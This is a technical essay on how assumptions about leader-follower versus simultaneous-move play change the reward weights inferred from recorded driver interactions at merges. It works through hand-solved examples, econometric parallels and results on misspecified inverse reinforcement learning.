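# Leader-follower and simultaneous-move assumptions in inferring drivers' reward functions

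## Inferring what drivers want from how two cars move

Reward inference works backwards from what people do to a formula for what they want. Traffic researchers use recorded car movements to estimate how much each driver cares about speed, comfort or a safe distance. They then use the estimates to simulate traffic, predict what other drivers will do or plan the movements of automated cars. Inference is harder when two drivers interact, because each driver's movements then depend on both what they want and what they expect the other to do.

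A car comes down a motorway on-ramp at 70 km/h, with 100 metres of merging lane left, next to a car doing 80 km/h in the nearest through lane. The through driver brakes and the other car moves in ahead. The through driver may be a cautious person who likes a long gap and would have slowed for anybody. The driver may also have braked out of courtesy, which the traffic researcher Hidas built into a model of lane changing as a form of cooperation between drivers. Or the merging driver may have been coming in anyway, and braking was the only way to avoid a crash. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) reserves the term "cut-in" for this last kind of lane change, into a gap so small that the car behind has to brake. These causes can also combine. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) describes a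 very cautious through driver who slows considerably for a timid merging car and also for an aggressive one. In every case, a recording of the two cars shows the through car slowing and the gap opening.

### Reward functions and noisy choice

A reward function scores a driver's possible trajectories by how much the driver wants them. Researchers usually write it as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. A simple one for the through driver, added up over the seconds of the merge, is

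$$R = -\,w_v\,(v-\bar v)^2 \;-\; w_a\,a^2 \;-\; w_g\,s^2$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\bar v$ the speed the driver would like, $a$ the acceleration or braking, and $s$ the amount by which the gap to the other car falls short of the gap the driver would like. The weights $w_v$, $w_a$ and $w_g$ describe the driver. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that the driver minimises it.

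*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller cost function of this type. The gap a driver wants grows with the driver's own speed and with the speed at which the two cars are closing, and a longer gap is not penalized. With steering, crossing traffic and a delay in perception added, there are ten parameters to estimate for every vehicle.

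If a driver always picks the best trajectory, doubling all the weights doesn't change the choice, so only their ratios matter. The most important ratio at a merge is the gap weight, which is how much the driver cares about a safe gap relative to the effort of speeding up or braking. Explaining the through driver's braking as caution amounts to claiming that this driver has a high gap weight. Explaining it as courtesy would require adding a term to the reward function for how well the other driver fares.

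Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the weights from behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they followed by GPS for twelve weeks, describing each route by 22 counts such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They point out that nobody can recover the exact weights from such data. Many sets of weights make an observed route the best one, and if all the weights are zero then every route is as good as every other. Real drivers also make imperfect choices, so there may be no sensible weights under which everything they did was optimal. Ziebart and colleagues deal with both problems by making behaviour a matter of probability:

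$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\text{reward})$$

An action's probability increases exponentially with its reward, so actions with equal rewards are equally likely. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable.

This is the noisily rational choice rule, or Boltzmann rationality. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) multiply the reward by a coefficient $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. They justify the rule by imagining someone who settles for choices that are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential one requires the fewest further assumptions. The rule remains "the default model of stochastic choice" in reinforcement learning,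 according to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026).

In an example with invented numbers, the through driver can brake or hold speed, and the analyst considers two types of driver, cautious and hurried. A cautious driver gets 2 units more reward from braking than from holding speed, and a hurried driver gets 1 unit less. With $\beta = 1$, the rule gives the cautious driver an 88% chance of braking and the hurried driver a 27% chance. If the analyst initially considers the two types equally likely, seeing the car brake should raise the probability that the driver is cautious from 50% to 77%.

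But those rewards apply only if the through driver expects the merging car to wait when nobody makes room for it. Suppose the through driver expects it to merge regardless. Holding speed would then lead to a near-collision, which both types hate, so braking is better by 6 units for the cautious driver and by 3 for the hurried one. Both types now brake more than 95% of the time, so seeing the driver brake raises the analyst's probability that the driver is cautious only from 50% to 51%. Both types have the same preferences as before; only the through driver's expectation about the merging car has changed, and the recording does not contain that expectation.

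In the taxi study, the weights and the map determined the value of each choice, because a road network does not react to a taxi. Jeon and colleagues warn that the analyst seldom sees the set of options a person was choosing from and may get it wrong. At a merge, even a correct list of options is not enough, because the value of each one also depends on what the other driver does. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, call the standard methods "fundamentally limited to the single-player setting". An analyst can still apply such a method to one driver of a pair, but must first decide how that driver takes the other car into account.

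### Interaction models

That decision is the interaction model: the assumption about what each driver knows or expects of the other when choosing how to move. All the common ones build on the best response, the action that is best for a driver given the other driver's action. Write $u_M$ and $u_T$ for the actions of the merging and the through driver, and $R_M$ and $R_T$ for their reward functions. The through driver's best response is then

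$$BR_T(u_M) = \arg\max_{u_T} R_T(u_M, u_T)$$

and $BR_M(u_T)$ is the same thing for the merging driver. An action here can be a single choice, such as braking, or a whole trajectory.

| Interaction model | Assumption | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each driver plans against a fixed prediction of the other (marked with a hat) and assumes the other will not react. | $u_T = BR_T(\hat u_M)$, $\; u_M = BR_M(\hat u_T)$ |
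| Known-trajectory | The human driver (here the through driver) is a follower who knows the other car's planned trajectory and best-responds to it. | $u_T = BR_T(u_M)$, with $u_M$ given |
| Simultaneous-move (Nash) | Each driver's action is a best response to the other's, and neither can commit first. | $u_T = BR_T(u_M)$ and $u_M = BR_M(u_T)$ |
| Leader-follower (Stackelberg) | The leader (here the merging driver) commits first and anticipates the response; the follower sees the leader's choice and best-responds. | $u_M = \arg\max_{u} R_M(u, BR_T(u))$, $\; u_T = BR_T(u_M)$ |

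The independent and known-trajectory models are easy to confuse because in both, the through driver treats the other car's path as settled. In the independent model, the driver guesses that path, for instance by assuming the other car will keep its present speed, and the guess can be wrong. The known-trajectory model instead assumes the driver knows the path the other car will really take. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that a human could hardly know this except over very short horizons. They were criticizing a line of planners for automated cars that includes the one Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016. Researchers more often use the independent model when they fit a single-driver method to traffic. Khakpour and colleagues note that they then either treat the other vehicles' movements as fixed predictions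 or assume that all the drivers share one utility.

The simultaneous-move model can have more than one solution. For the same merge and the same reward functions, there can be one equilibrium in which the through driver brakes because they expect the other car to come in, and another in which the merging driver waits because they expect the through car to hold its speed. In the game that Khakpour and colleagues solve by computer, the solution depends on the starting guess as well as the drivers' parameters. They say that they use the equilibrium as a computational device and do not claim that drivers solve games.

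A leader-follower model has to specify who leads. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this as a single yes-or-no input. Researchers also define "follower" differently. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), the follower does not see the leader's action and picks the action that gives the best result if the leader does what is worst for it. The leader expects this and goes ahead. Such a follower brakes to guard against a move the other driver may never make. The same paper allows both drivers to take the same role, so two leaders can meet at one gap.

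Choosing a model for a given situation is partly a matter of judgement. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, bases the choice on whether the encounter is closer to simultaneous negotiation or to sequential commitment. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses a simultaneous-move game when it is unclear who leads. According to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), drivers in realistic traffic rarely have one action that is best whatever the other driver does. If they usually did, the choice of model would matter much less, because the independent, known-trajectory and simultaneous-move models would all predict that action, though a leader might still depart from it to change what the follower does.

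Any of these models can allow for noisy choice. Song's cut-in model does so for simultaneous moves. The driver changing lanes chooses between cutting in and staying, and the driver behind chooses between yielding and carrying on. Each driver is more likely to choose an action the higher its expected reward, given the other driver's probabilities. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium.

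### Plans and reactions

The definitions so far don't specify how long a commitment lasts. Peters and colleagues distinguish two cases by what the players know. In the open-loop case, players know only the starting state, and each fixes a whole plan at the outset. In the feedback case, players see the current state at every moment and choose rules for reacting to it.

In the opening example from Fisac and colleagues, you are about to pass a lorry when a car comes up fast behind you, trying to squeeze through ahead of you. You could brake to give it room, or accelerate to close the gap early enough to deter the other driver. In an open-loop simultaneous-move game, you take the other driver's whole plan as fixed, so you would accelerate only because you want to go faster or want the gap for yourself. In a feedback game, you know that the other driver will see the gap closing and may give up,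 so you might accelerate briefly just to deter them. An analyst who assumes open-loop play therefore has to explain the acceleration by your preference for speed or position, while one who assumes feedback play can also explain it as an attempt to influence the other driver.

Peters and colleagues defend open-loop play for drivers who can't see what is coming, or who don't think ahead about what they will learn. Researchers also often re-solve an open-loop game repeatedly as the cars move, which lets the plans change even though no driver in the model foresees the change. Leader-follower games can also be open-loop or feedback, and *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) examines when each is optimal for a leader who revises its beliefs about the follower partway through. In the feedback version that Fisac and colleagues use for long-range planning, the automated car commits to half a second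 of movement, the human responds, and the process repeats, whereas under the known-trajectory assumption the human responds to the whole plan at once.

### How the games reached traffic research

Both game models predate their use on roads. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described leader-follower competition between firms in his 1934 book *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. One firm sets its output first, knowing that its rival will adjust. The mathematician John Nash defined the Nash equilibrium around 1950.

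*A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) models on-ramp merging as a simultaneous-move game, using videotaped traffic. Many earlier studies had looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car. In Kita's model, each driver affects the other, because each forecasts the other's action and chooses the best response to that forecast. As Song summarises the game, the merging car merges or waits, the through car gives way or doesn't, and the payoffs depend on time to collision. The through car gives way by moving to the next lane, whereas the driver in the example above brakes. Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* describes the game as having mixed strategies, in which drivers choose among their actions with certain probabilities.

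Yoo and Langari followed their 2012 Stackelberg model of ordinary highway lane changes with a model of merging. In the merging game, the car on the ramp leads and the car in the through lane best-responds. Each driver has an aggressiveness between 0 and 1, which affects how much clear road the driver wants ahead and how much room the driver needs before changing lanes. If the follower has several equally good responses, the leader assumes the follower will choose the one worst for the leader, whereas the hardware-in-the-loop controller assumes the one best for the leader. Yoo and Langari set the aggressiveness by hand and watched what the cars did.

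Reward inference works through such a game in reverse. The analyst knows the trajectories but not the aggressiveness or the gap weight, and searches for the values whose solution comes closest to what the cars did. This is an inverse game, the problem of finding the players' reward functions from their joint behaviour under an assumed interaction model. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Choose Your Game Wisely* that researchers usually specify the structure of the interaction as part of the model, then use driving data to tune the parameters or check the resulting behaviour. If that structure is wrong about what the drivers expected of each other, the error can distort the inferred weights, which are among the few things the analyst can still adjust. A high gap weight for the through driver at the on-ramp may therefore reflect the assumed structure as well as the driver's preference.

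## How the assumed order of moves changes the estimate

A merge small enough to solve by hand shows how far the structure can push the estimate. Left alone, the merging driver M and the through driver T would reach the end of the ramp side by side, and both would like M to end up $D = 10$ metres ahead. M can gain $x$ metres by speeding up and T can give $y$ metres by braking, which leaves a shortfall of $s = D - x - y$. Each driver minimises a cost made up of their own effort and the shortfall:

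$$C_M = x^2 + \theta_M s^2, \qquad C_T = y^2 + \theta_T s^2$$

$\theta$ is the driver's gap weight. A driver with a weight of 1 minds a missing metre of gap as much as a metre's worth of speeding up or braking. Because the penalties are squared, the first metre of effort adds little and each further metre adds more, so neither driver will open the whole gap alone. The analyst sees $x$ and $y$, knows $D$, and wants to estimate the two drivers' weights.

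### One merge, three answers

Take T first. Braking slightly harder adds to T's effort cost at a rate of $2y$ and reduces T's shortfall cost at a rate of $2\theta_T s$. T does best where the two rates are equal, so

$$y = \theta_T s, \qquad \theta_T = \frac{y}{s}$$

This holds if T follows, if both drivers move at the same time, and under the known-trajectory assumption, because T best-responds to M's actual $x$ in all three cases.

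The assumed order of moves changes the estimate of $\theta_M$. In the simultaneous-move model, M takes T's braking as fixed, so M's condition has the same form as T's, $x = \theta_M s$, which gives $\theta_M = x/s$.

A leader knows better than to treat T's braking as settled. Substituting $s = D - x - y$ into T's condition gives T's response to any $x$:

$$y = \frac{\theta_T}{1+\theta_T}\,(D - x)$$

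For every extra metre that M gains, T brakes by $\theta_T/(1+\theta_T)$ of a metre less. The shortfall therefore shrinks by only $1/(1+\theta_T)$ of a metre, and speeding up is a worse bargain for M than it looked. M's condition becomes

$$x = \theta_M s\left(1 + \frac{dy}{dx}\right) = \frac{\theta_M s}{1+\theta_T}, \qquad \theta_M = (1+\theta_T)\,\frac{x}{s}$$

The term $dy/dx$ is the effect of M's action on T's response. The two conditions differ only in this term, which the simultaneous-move model sets to zero.

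If both true weights are 1 and M leads, M speeds up by $x = 2$, T brakes by $y = 4$, and the gap ends up $s = 4$ metres shorter than the drivers wanted. If they moved simultaneously, each would contribute 3.33 metres and the shortfall would also be 3.33 metres. Leading therefore lets M contribute less and makes T contribute more, which lowers M's cost from 22.2 to 20 and raises T's from 22.2 to 32.

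An analyst with this recording gets a different pair of drivers from each model.

| Assumed model | Inferred $\theta_M$ | Inferred $\theta_T$ | Predicted $x$ and $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M leads (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 and 4 |
| Simultaneous moves | 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 4 |
| T leads | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 and 4 |

If T is assumed to be the leader, the estimated weights are $x/s = 0.5$ for M, the follower, and $(1+\theta_M)\,y/s = 1.5$ for T. T then appears to care three times as much about the gap as M does, although the two drivers care about it equally.

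All three models fit the recording exactly, as expected when the analyst chooses two weights to match two measurements. Any merge in which both drivers contribute something and some shortfall remains will give positive weights under all three models, so no single merge of this kind can rule any of them out. Fits to recorded traffic have many more data points per weight, but different models can fit almost equally well there too.

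M speeds up by only 2 metres because M expects T to do most of the rest. The simultaneous-move model leaves out that expectation, so the analyst mistakes M's small speed-up for indifference to safety. This would matter if the analyst used the estimate to predict M's behaviour elsewhere. Next to a driver who cannot brake at all ($y = 0$), the real M would speed up by 5 metres, while the simultaneous-move estimate predicts that M would speed up by 3.33 metres and accept a gap a third smaller.

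The direction of the error depends on the sign of $dy/dx$. Here T does less when M does more, so $dy/dx$ is negative and the simultaneous-move model understates M's weight on the gap. If M instead accelerated hard to startle T into braking harder, $dy/dx$ would be positive and the model would overstate that weight.

*Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Hang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of the leader's extra term in a fuller model. Hang and colleagues gave three automated cars, all turning left, fixed weights on safety and progress, then solved the same encounters with simultaneous moves and with a leader, the car nearer in time to the point of conflict. The leader's speed differed between the two solutions, most visibly when it and its rival were about equally aggressive. This agrees with the algebra, in which only the leader's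 condition changes. The followers' speeds hardly changed, whereas in the hand-solved merge T's braking rises from 3.33 to 4 metres when M leads. The two solutions also led to similar decisions overall, which suggests that the consequences of the assumed order can be small.

### What more recordings can settle

M's weight is not identifiable from merges that differ only in the desired gap $D$. However many of these merges the analyst records, they cannot determine the weight without already knowing the order of moves. Suppose the analyst films the same two drivers again when they want a gap of 20 metres instead of 10. With M leading, $x$, $y$ and $s$ all double, to 4, 8 and 8. The ratios $x/s$ and $y/s$ stay the same, so each model returns the same weights as before, and each set of weights predicts the new merge perfectly.

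Changing M's partner helps reveal a wrong assumption about the order of moves. Suppose M, still leading with a weight of 1, meets a more cautious through driver with $\theta_T = 3$. M now speeds up by only 0.59 metres, because this T will brake by 7.06. The simultaneous-move estimate of M's weight, 0.5, predicts 1.11 metres. An analyst who refits the simultaneous-move model instead of predicting from it will get a weight of 0.5 with the old partner and 0.25 with the new one, as though M had become more careless, although the weight under the correct model is 1 both times.

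With two partners the analyst can even estimate the order of moves. Let $\lambda$ be the share of T's response that M takes into account:

$$\frac{x}{s} = \theta_M\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{\theta_T}{1+\theta_T}\right)$$

Simultaneous moves correspond to $\lambda = 0$ and leadership by M to $\lambda = 1$. The two meetings give $0.5 = \theta_M(1 - \lambda/2)$ and $0.25 = \theta_M(1 - 3\lambda/4)$, and the only solution is $\lambda = 1$ and $\theta_M = 1$.

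Economists worked through the same problem in the 1980s, with firms in place of drivers. A competitive firm takes the market price as given, much as M takes T's braking as given in the simultaneous-move model. A cartel allows for the effect of its own output on the price, as a leader allows for the follower's response. The economist sees prices and quantities but not costs. In *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, Bresnahan (1982) shows that if the demand and cost curves are straight lines, moving the demand curve up and down cannot distinguish the two cases. Any resulting prices and quantities fit both competitive firms with one cost curve and a cartel with a lower, flatter one. Tilting the demand curve around the current price and quantity does distinguish them, because a cartel would change its price and output but competitive firms would not.

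T's response line behaves the same way. A larger $D$ raises the line without changing its slope, while a new partner changes the slope. The principle also applies to curves. According to *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2026), an economist can recover both the firms' costs and how they compete exactly when something in the data changes the slope and height of the demand curve together. The paper corrects a more complicated condition that economists had relied on since 1982.

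Variety in the partner's behaviour matters even when the analyst assumes the right order of moves. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study a leader who wants to learn the reward function of a noisily rational follower. If the leader always uses the same strategy, the follower's choices depend only on how well each action does on average against that strategy. Two reward functions can therefore produce the same choices against that strategy but different choices against others. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of such data can guarantee the leader a good strategy. They propose that the leader deliberately vary its strategy in the ways that reveal most about the follower's rewards. The leader's remaining loss then shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of rounds. T's cost function in the hand-solved merge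 can be learned without this variation because it contains a single weight, but one with ten parameters might not be.

An automated car could try this on the drivers around it, within the limits of safety. A researcher with a camera above an on-ramp has to rely on the variation that occurs in the traffic, and will seldom see the same driver merge twice. Pooling different drivers partly makes up for this. If merging drivers' weights are unrelated to those of the through drivers they meet, then a simultaneous-move analysis of traffic in which M leads should make merging drivers look more careless the more cautious their partners are. But hurried drivers may also choose cautious ones to merge in front of, which would produce the same pattern even if the analysis assumed the correct order of moves.

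### When the through driver guesses wrong

So far T has known what M would do, so T's estimate stayed the same when the model switched from simultaneous moves to leadership by M. Such knowledge is a lot to expect of a driver. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, criticise Kita's 1999 merging game for assuming perfect information, since a driver on an ordinary road learns about other cars only by looking.

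Suppose T has a weight of 1 but expects M to hold speed, so that T plans for $x = 0$. T brakes by 5 metres. M speeds up by 2 anyway and the shortfall is 3. An analyst who makes the known-trajectory assumption believes that T knew about those 2 metres and chose to brake by 5 regardless. The formula gives

$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{y}{D - x - y} = \frac{5}{10-2-5} = \frac{5}{3}$$

The analyst mistakes T's forecasting error for extra caution, so the estimate is two thirds too high. If T had expected M to gain 4 metres, T would have braked by only 3, leaving a shortfall of 5, and the analyst would have inferred a weight of 0.6.

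The independent model infers the correct value for this T, $5/(10-0-5) = 1$, provided the analyst uses the forecast that T actually made. But a T who anticipates that M will speed up brakes by only 4, and an analyst who assumes that T expected no help from M infers $4/(10-0-4) = 0.67$. The independent model therefore understates the caution of a driver who anticipated the other car speeding up, while the known-trajectory assumption overstates the caution of one who didn't. The analyst can't tell from one merge whether the driver anticipated it.

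Observing several merges could distinguish the two cases if M's acceleration varies for reasons unrelated to $D$, such as the power of M's engine. A T with a weight of 1 who knows $x$ brakes half a metre less for each extra metre that M gains, while a T who always plans for $x = 0$ brakes by the same amount whatever M does.

Real drivers probably fall somewhere in between. If T initially expects M not to accelerate, T will see M pulling ahead after a second or so and ease off the brake. The recording therefore provides more evidence about T's forecast early in the merge and more about what T wants later, which is a reason to be careful with any method that treats both parts the same way.

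### Go or yield

Many traffic studies record only who went first. For such data, the estimate comes from inequalities, which state that the outcome of the action a driver chose must have been at least as good for that driver as the outcome of the alternative. *Empirical models of discrete games* (1991), which extended statistical models of one person's choices to several people's, points out that the equations depend on the structure of the game and on the solution concept. The assumed order of moves affects what counts as the outcome of the alternative.

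M can go (G) or wait (W), and T can yield (Y) or hold speed (H). In the recording, M went and T yielded. $R_T(G,Y)$ denotes T's reward from that outcome, and the other rewards are written the same way.

| Assumed model | What the outcome implies about M | What the outcome implies about T |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | $R_M(G,Y) \ge R_M(W,Y)$ | $R_T(G,Y) \ge R_T(G,H)$ |
| M leads | $R_M(G,Y) \ge R_M(W,H)$ | $R_T(G,Y) \ge R_T(G,H)$ |
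| T leads | $R_M(G,Y) \ge R_M(W,Y)$ | $R_T(G,Y) \ge R_T(W,H)$ |

The leader's inequality requires a guess about what the follower would have done if the leader had chosen differently. The table assumes that T would have held speed if M had waited, and that M would have waited if T had held speed. Both assumptions seem reasonable when neither driver wants a collision and T has no reason to brake for a waiting car.

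If the analyst assumes that M leads or that both move at once, the recording implies that T would rather brake than nearly hit a car that is coming in. Practically every driver would, so the analyst learns almost nothing about T. If the analyst assumes that T leads, the same recording implies that T would rather let M in than drive on past while M waits. A yield that looked forced under the other assumptions now looks like a preference for letting M in, which a traffic researcher might call courtesy.

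Some invented rewards show the size of the change. In each cell M's reward comes first.

| | T yields | T holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 0, −2 | −10, −10 |
| **M waits** | −2, −1 | −3, 0 |

If M leads, M goes and T yields, which leaves T 2 units worse off than if it had driven on undisturbed. If T leads, T holds its speed and M waits. So an analyst who sees M go and T yield, but believes that T led, has to raise T's reward for this outcome from −2 to at least 0.

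If the analyst models choice as noisy, the inequality no longer has to hold in every merge, but the error remains. With $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards, a leading T would yield 12% of the time, so the analyst could attribute a single yield to noise. If through drivers yield in 95% of such merges, noise can no longer explain it. To reproduce that rate, the analyst must conclude that T prefers letting M in by about 2.9 units, when T actually prefers not letting M in by 2 units.

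Wrongly treating M as the leader does less harm than wrongly treating T as the leader. Suppose T leads and could have kept M out, but lets M in out of kindness. An analyst who assumes M leads will conclude only that T prefers braking to a near-collision. That conclusion is true, but it leaves out T's kindness.

With simultaneous moves, the invented game has two equilibria, "M goes, T yields" and "M waits, T holds speed", and an analyst's rule for choosing between them can add an inequality on the drivers' rewards. In Zhang, Han and Grammatico's *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023), the merging car picks the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. If an analyst assumed that real drivers do the same, seeing M go would imply that M gains more by going than T loses by yielding, which the recording alone does not show.

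Zhang and colleagues also prove that one cannot tell from certain merges whether the merging car led. They assume that the merging car always does at least as well when the other cars yield, and that yielding has some disadvantage for those cars. Then any simultaneous-move equilibrium in which the others yield is also a solution of the game in which the merging car leads. This is because the merging car is already making its best choice among the outcomes where the others yield, and no outcome where they assert themselves would be better for it, so it would gain nothing by committing first to a different action.

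How often drivers yield is more informative than a single yield. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulated merges from varied starting positions for each set of beliefs about the other cars. Those cars yielded more often when the merging car led and less often when they led. An analyst who assumes the wrong leader can therefore match an observed yielding rate only by changing the drivers' estimated reward functions.

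Lin and Tian remark that one simultaneous-move model of on-ramp merging may fail to capture courtesy unless the modeller includes it in the rewards. Kang and Rakha also assume simultaneous moves. In their model, the merging driver can change lanes, wait or overtake, and the through driver can yield or block. After they fitted the payoffs to recorded freeway merges, the model predicted about 86% of decisions correctly. The fitted payoffs could still be wrong, since a model with a different order of moves and different payoffs might predict the same decisions.

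Blevins (2015), in *Structural Estimation of Sequential Games of Complete Information*, illustrates the general danger with firms deciding whether to enter a market. If one firm can commit first, a simultaneous-move model mixes up the effects of moving first with the payoffs. Yoon (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Sequential Games of Incomplete Information with Multiple Equilibria*, measured the effect of assuming the wrong order by simulating two firms with known payoffs. Each firm's payoff from entering fell if its rival also entered, by 6 units for firm 1 and 4 for firm 2. Yoon then fitted the simulated choices with the right order and with the wrong one.

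| True order | Fitted order | Effect on firm 1 (true −6) | Effect on firm 2 (true −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 first | Firm 1 first | −6.05 | −4.01 |
| Firm 1 first | Simultaneous | −0.99 | −1.62 |
| Simultaneous | Simultaneous | −5.99 | −3.99 |
| Simultaneous | Firm 1 first | −3.07 | −0.92 |

These figures are averages over 1,000 simulations of 5,000 markets each. When firm 1 really moves first, the simultaneous-move fit makes it appear almost unaffected by competition. This is probably because firm 1 enters knowing that its entry will keep firm 2 out, the same anticipation that made M look indifferent to the gap. More data did not help, as the estimate was −1.20 with 500 markets and a more precise −0.99 with 5,000.

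In Yoon's model, the follower's estimate is also wrong, unlike in the hand-solved merge. Yoon's firms have private information, so a firm that moves simultaneously knows only how likely its rival is to enter, while a follower sees whether the rival entered. In the hand-solved merge, T can work out $x$ under either order of moves. Drivers are surely more like Yoon's firms in having private information, so it would be unwise to assume that the estimate of the follower's weight is unaffected by the assumed order in real traffic.

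Yoon also fitted models to Walmart and Kmart store openings across 2,065 American counties. A 10% rise in Kmart's probability of entering lowers Walmart's by 3.3% if moves are assumed to be simultaneous, and by 6.8% if the order can vary from county to county. The true figure is unknown. To separate order from payoffs, Yoon relies on a variable that changes a chain's payoff without changing who moves first, in this case the number of the chain's own stores nearby. An analyst of merges would need an equivalent, such as the new partner in the hand-solved example.

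Kline (2018) observes that most work on estimating payoffs in games assumes a solution concept, and that if the assumption is false, the model is misspecified, meaning it does not match the process that produced the behaviour. Kline instead takes the payoffs as known and estimates how people decide. This might work for drivers in a simulator if the experimenter paid them according to a stated formula and their ordinary dislike of crashing did not affect their choices.

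### What these small games leave out

Each driver above makes one choice and sticks to it, but in a real merge both drivers keep looking and adjusting for several seconds. Kang and Rakha therefore have their drivers play the same game repeatedly, adding up payoffs from earlier rounds, so that a driver who has decided to yield doesn't reconsider at every small change in speed. Their drivers can also start out competing and end up cooperating. An analyst who treated one instant of such a merge as a complete game could easily mistake a driver's persistence for a strong preference.

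Feedback play also makes the two models more alike, because both drivers' conditions then contain a term like the leader's $dy/dx$, even if the drivers always choose at the same time. The difference between simultaneous moves and leadership is probably greatest in one-shot, open-loop games like the hand-solved merge, and the factor of two in M's weight is not a forecast for real data. The order of moves can also vary between encounters. Li and colleagues found that drivers changed their behaviour at the same time in some recorded encounters and one after the other in others.

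The leader in the hand-solved merge also knows T's weight, which no real driver knows. If M leads and wrongly believes that T's weight is 3, M speeds up by only 0.59 metres and the real T brakes by 4.71 metres. An analyst who correctly assumes that M leads, but also assumes that M knew T's weight, then infers a gap weight of 0.25 for M instead of 1. This is worse than the error from the simultaneous-move model when M judged T correctly.

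So far, the analyst has known that both drivers want 10 metres. An analyst who thought they wanted 8 would calculate a shortfall of 2 metres in the original merge instead of 4. Using the simultaneous-move model, that analyst would correctly give M a weight of 1 but wrongly give T a weight of 2.

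## How far a wrong model of behaviour can mislead reward inference

In the hand-solved merge, assuming the wrong order of moves halved one driver's gap weight. There is a general theory of such errors, mostly for one person acting alone. It treats the analyst's assumption as a behavioural model, a rule $f$ that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person really follows some rule $g$. The analyst looks for a reward function $\hat R$ that reproduces, under the assumed rule, what a person with the true reward function $R$ did:

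$$f(\hat R) = g(R)$$

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) uses this set-up to distinguish two problems. The first is ambiguity, where two reward functions may produce the same behaviour even if the assumed rule is correct, and then no amount of data can tell them apart. The second is misspecification, where $f$ differs from $g$ and a false reward function fits the behaviour. In the hand-solved merge, simultaneous moves with weights of 0.5 and 1 produce the same movements as leadership by M with weights of 1 and 1, so an analyst who assumes the wrong rule gets a unique, perfectly fitting answer with incorrect weights.

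A careful analyst can see ambiguity because the range of estimates stays wide however much data is added. If the model is misspecified, more data narrows the range around the wrong value. In Yoon's simulations of firms, using ten times as many markets only made the wrong estimate more precise.

### When a nearly correct model is good enough

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model of behaviour guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward function. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as its predictions get worse.

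Without further assumptions, a nearly correct model of behaviour can still give a badly wrong estimate of the reward. For any model with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's but whose reward parameters are far from the estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two settings of the parameters.

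In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ sets whether they like low numbers ($\theta$ near 0) or high ones ($\theta$ near 1). The analyst sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact, this person likes low numbers but gives a billion times the usual weight to a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the extra weight hardly changes the overall probabilities, but the one recorded choice falls inside that interval.

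Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirks would have to occur at exactly the recorded actions. For example, a driver would have to strongly favour braking at 2.31 m/s² but not at 2.30 m/s².

They then prove a more hopeful result from two assumptions. The first rules out ambiguity: under the true model, exactly one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best. The second, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the parameters change, everywhere and by at least a fixed amount $c$. Roughly, if raising a parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Under these assumptions,

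$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour at the true reward parameters, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the model's error lowers the limit on the error in the weights by only about 30%.

Their experiments agree with the hopeful result. In small grid worlds, simulated people headed for a goal past lava, with a 30% chance at each step of slipping in an unintended direction. Some underestimated the slipping and others cared too little about the future, but the analyst assumed they did neither. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the divergence was small. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a pad, and inferred the pad's position from their play.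 The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players, then shifted the analyst's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model shifted.

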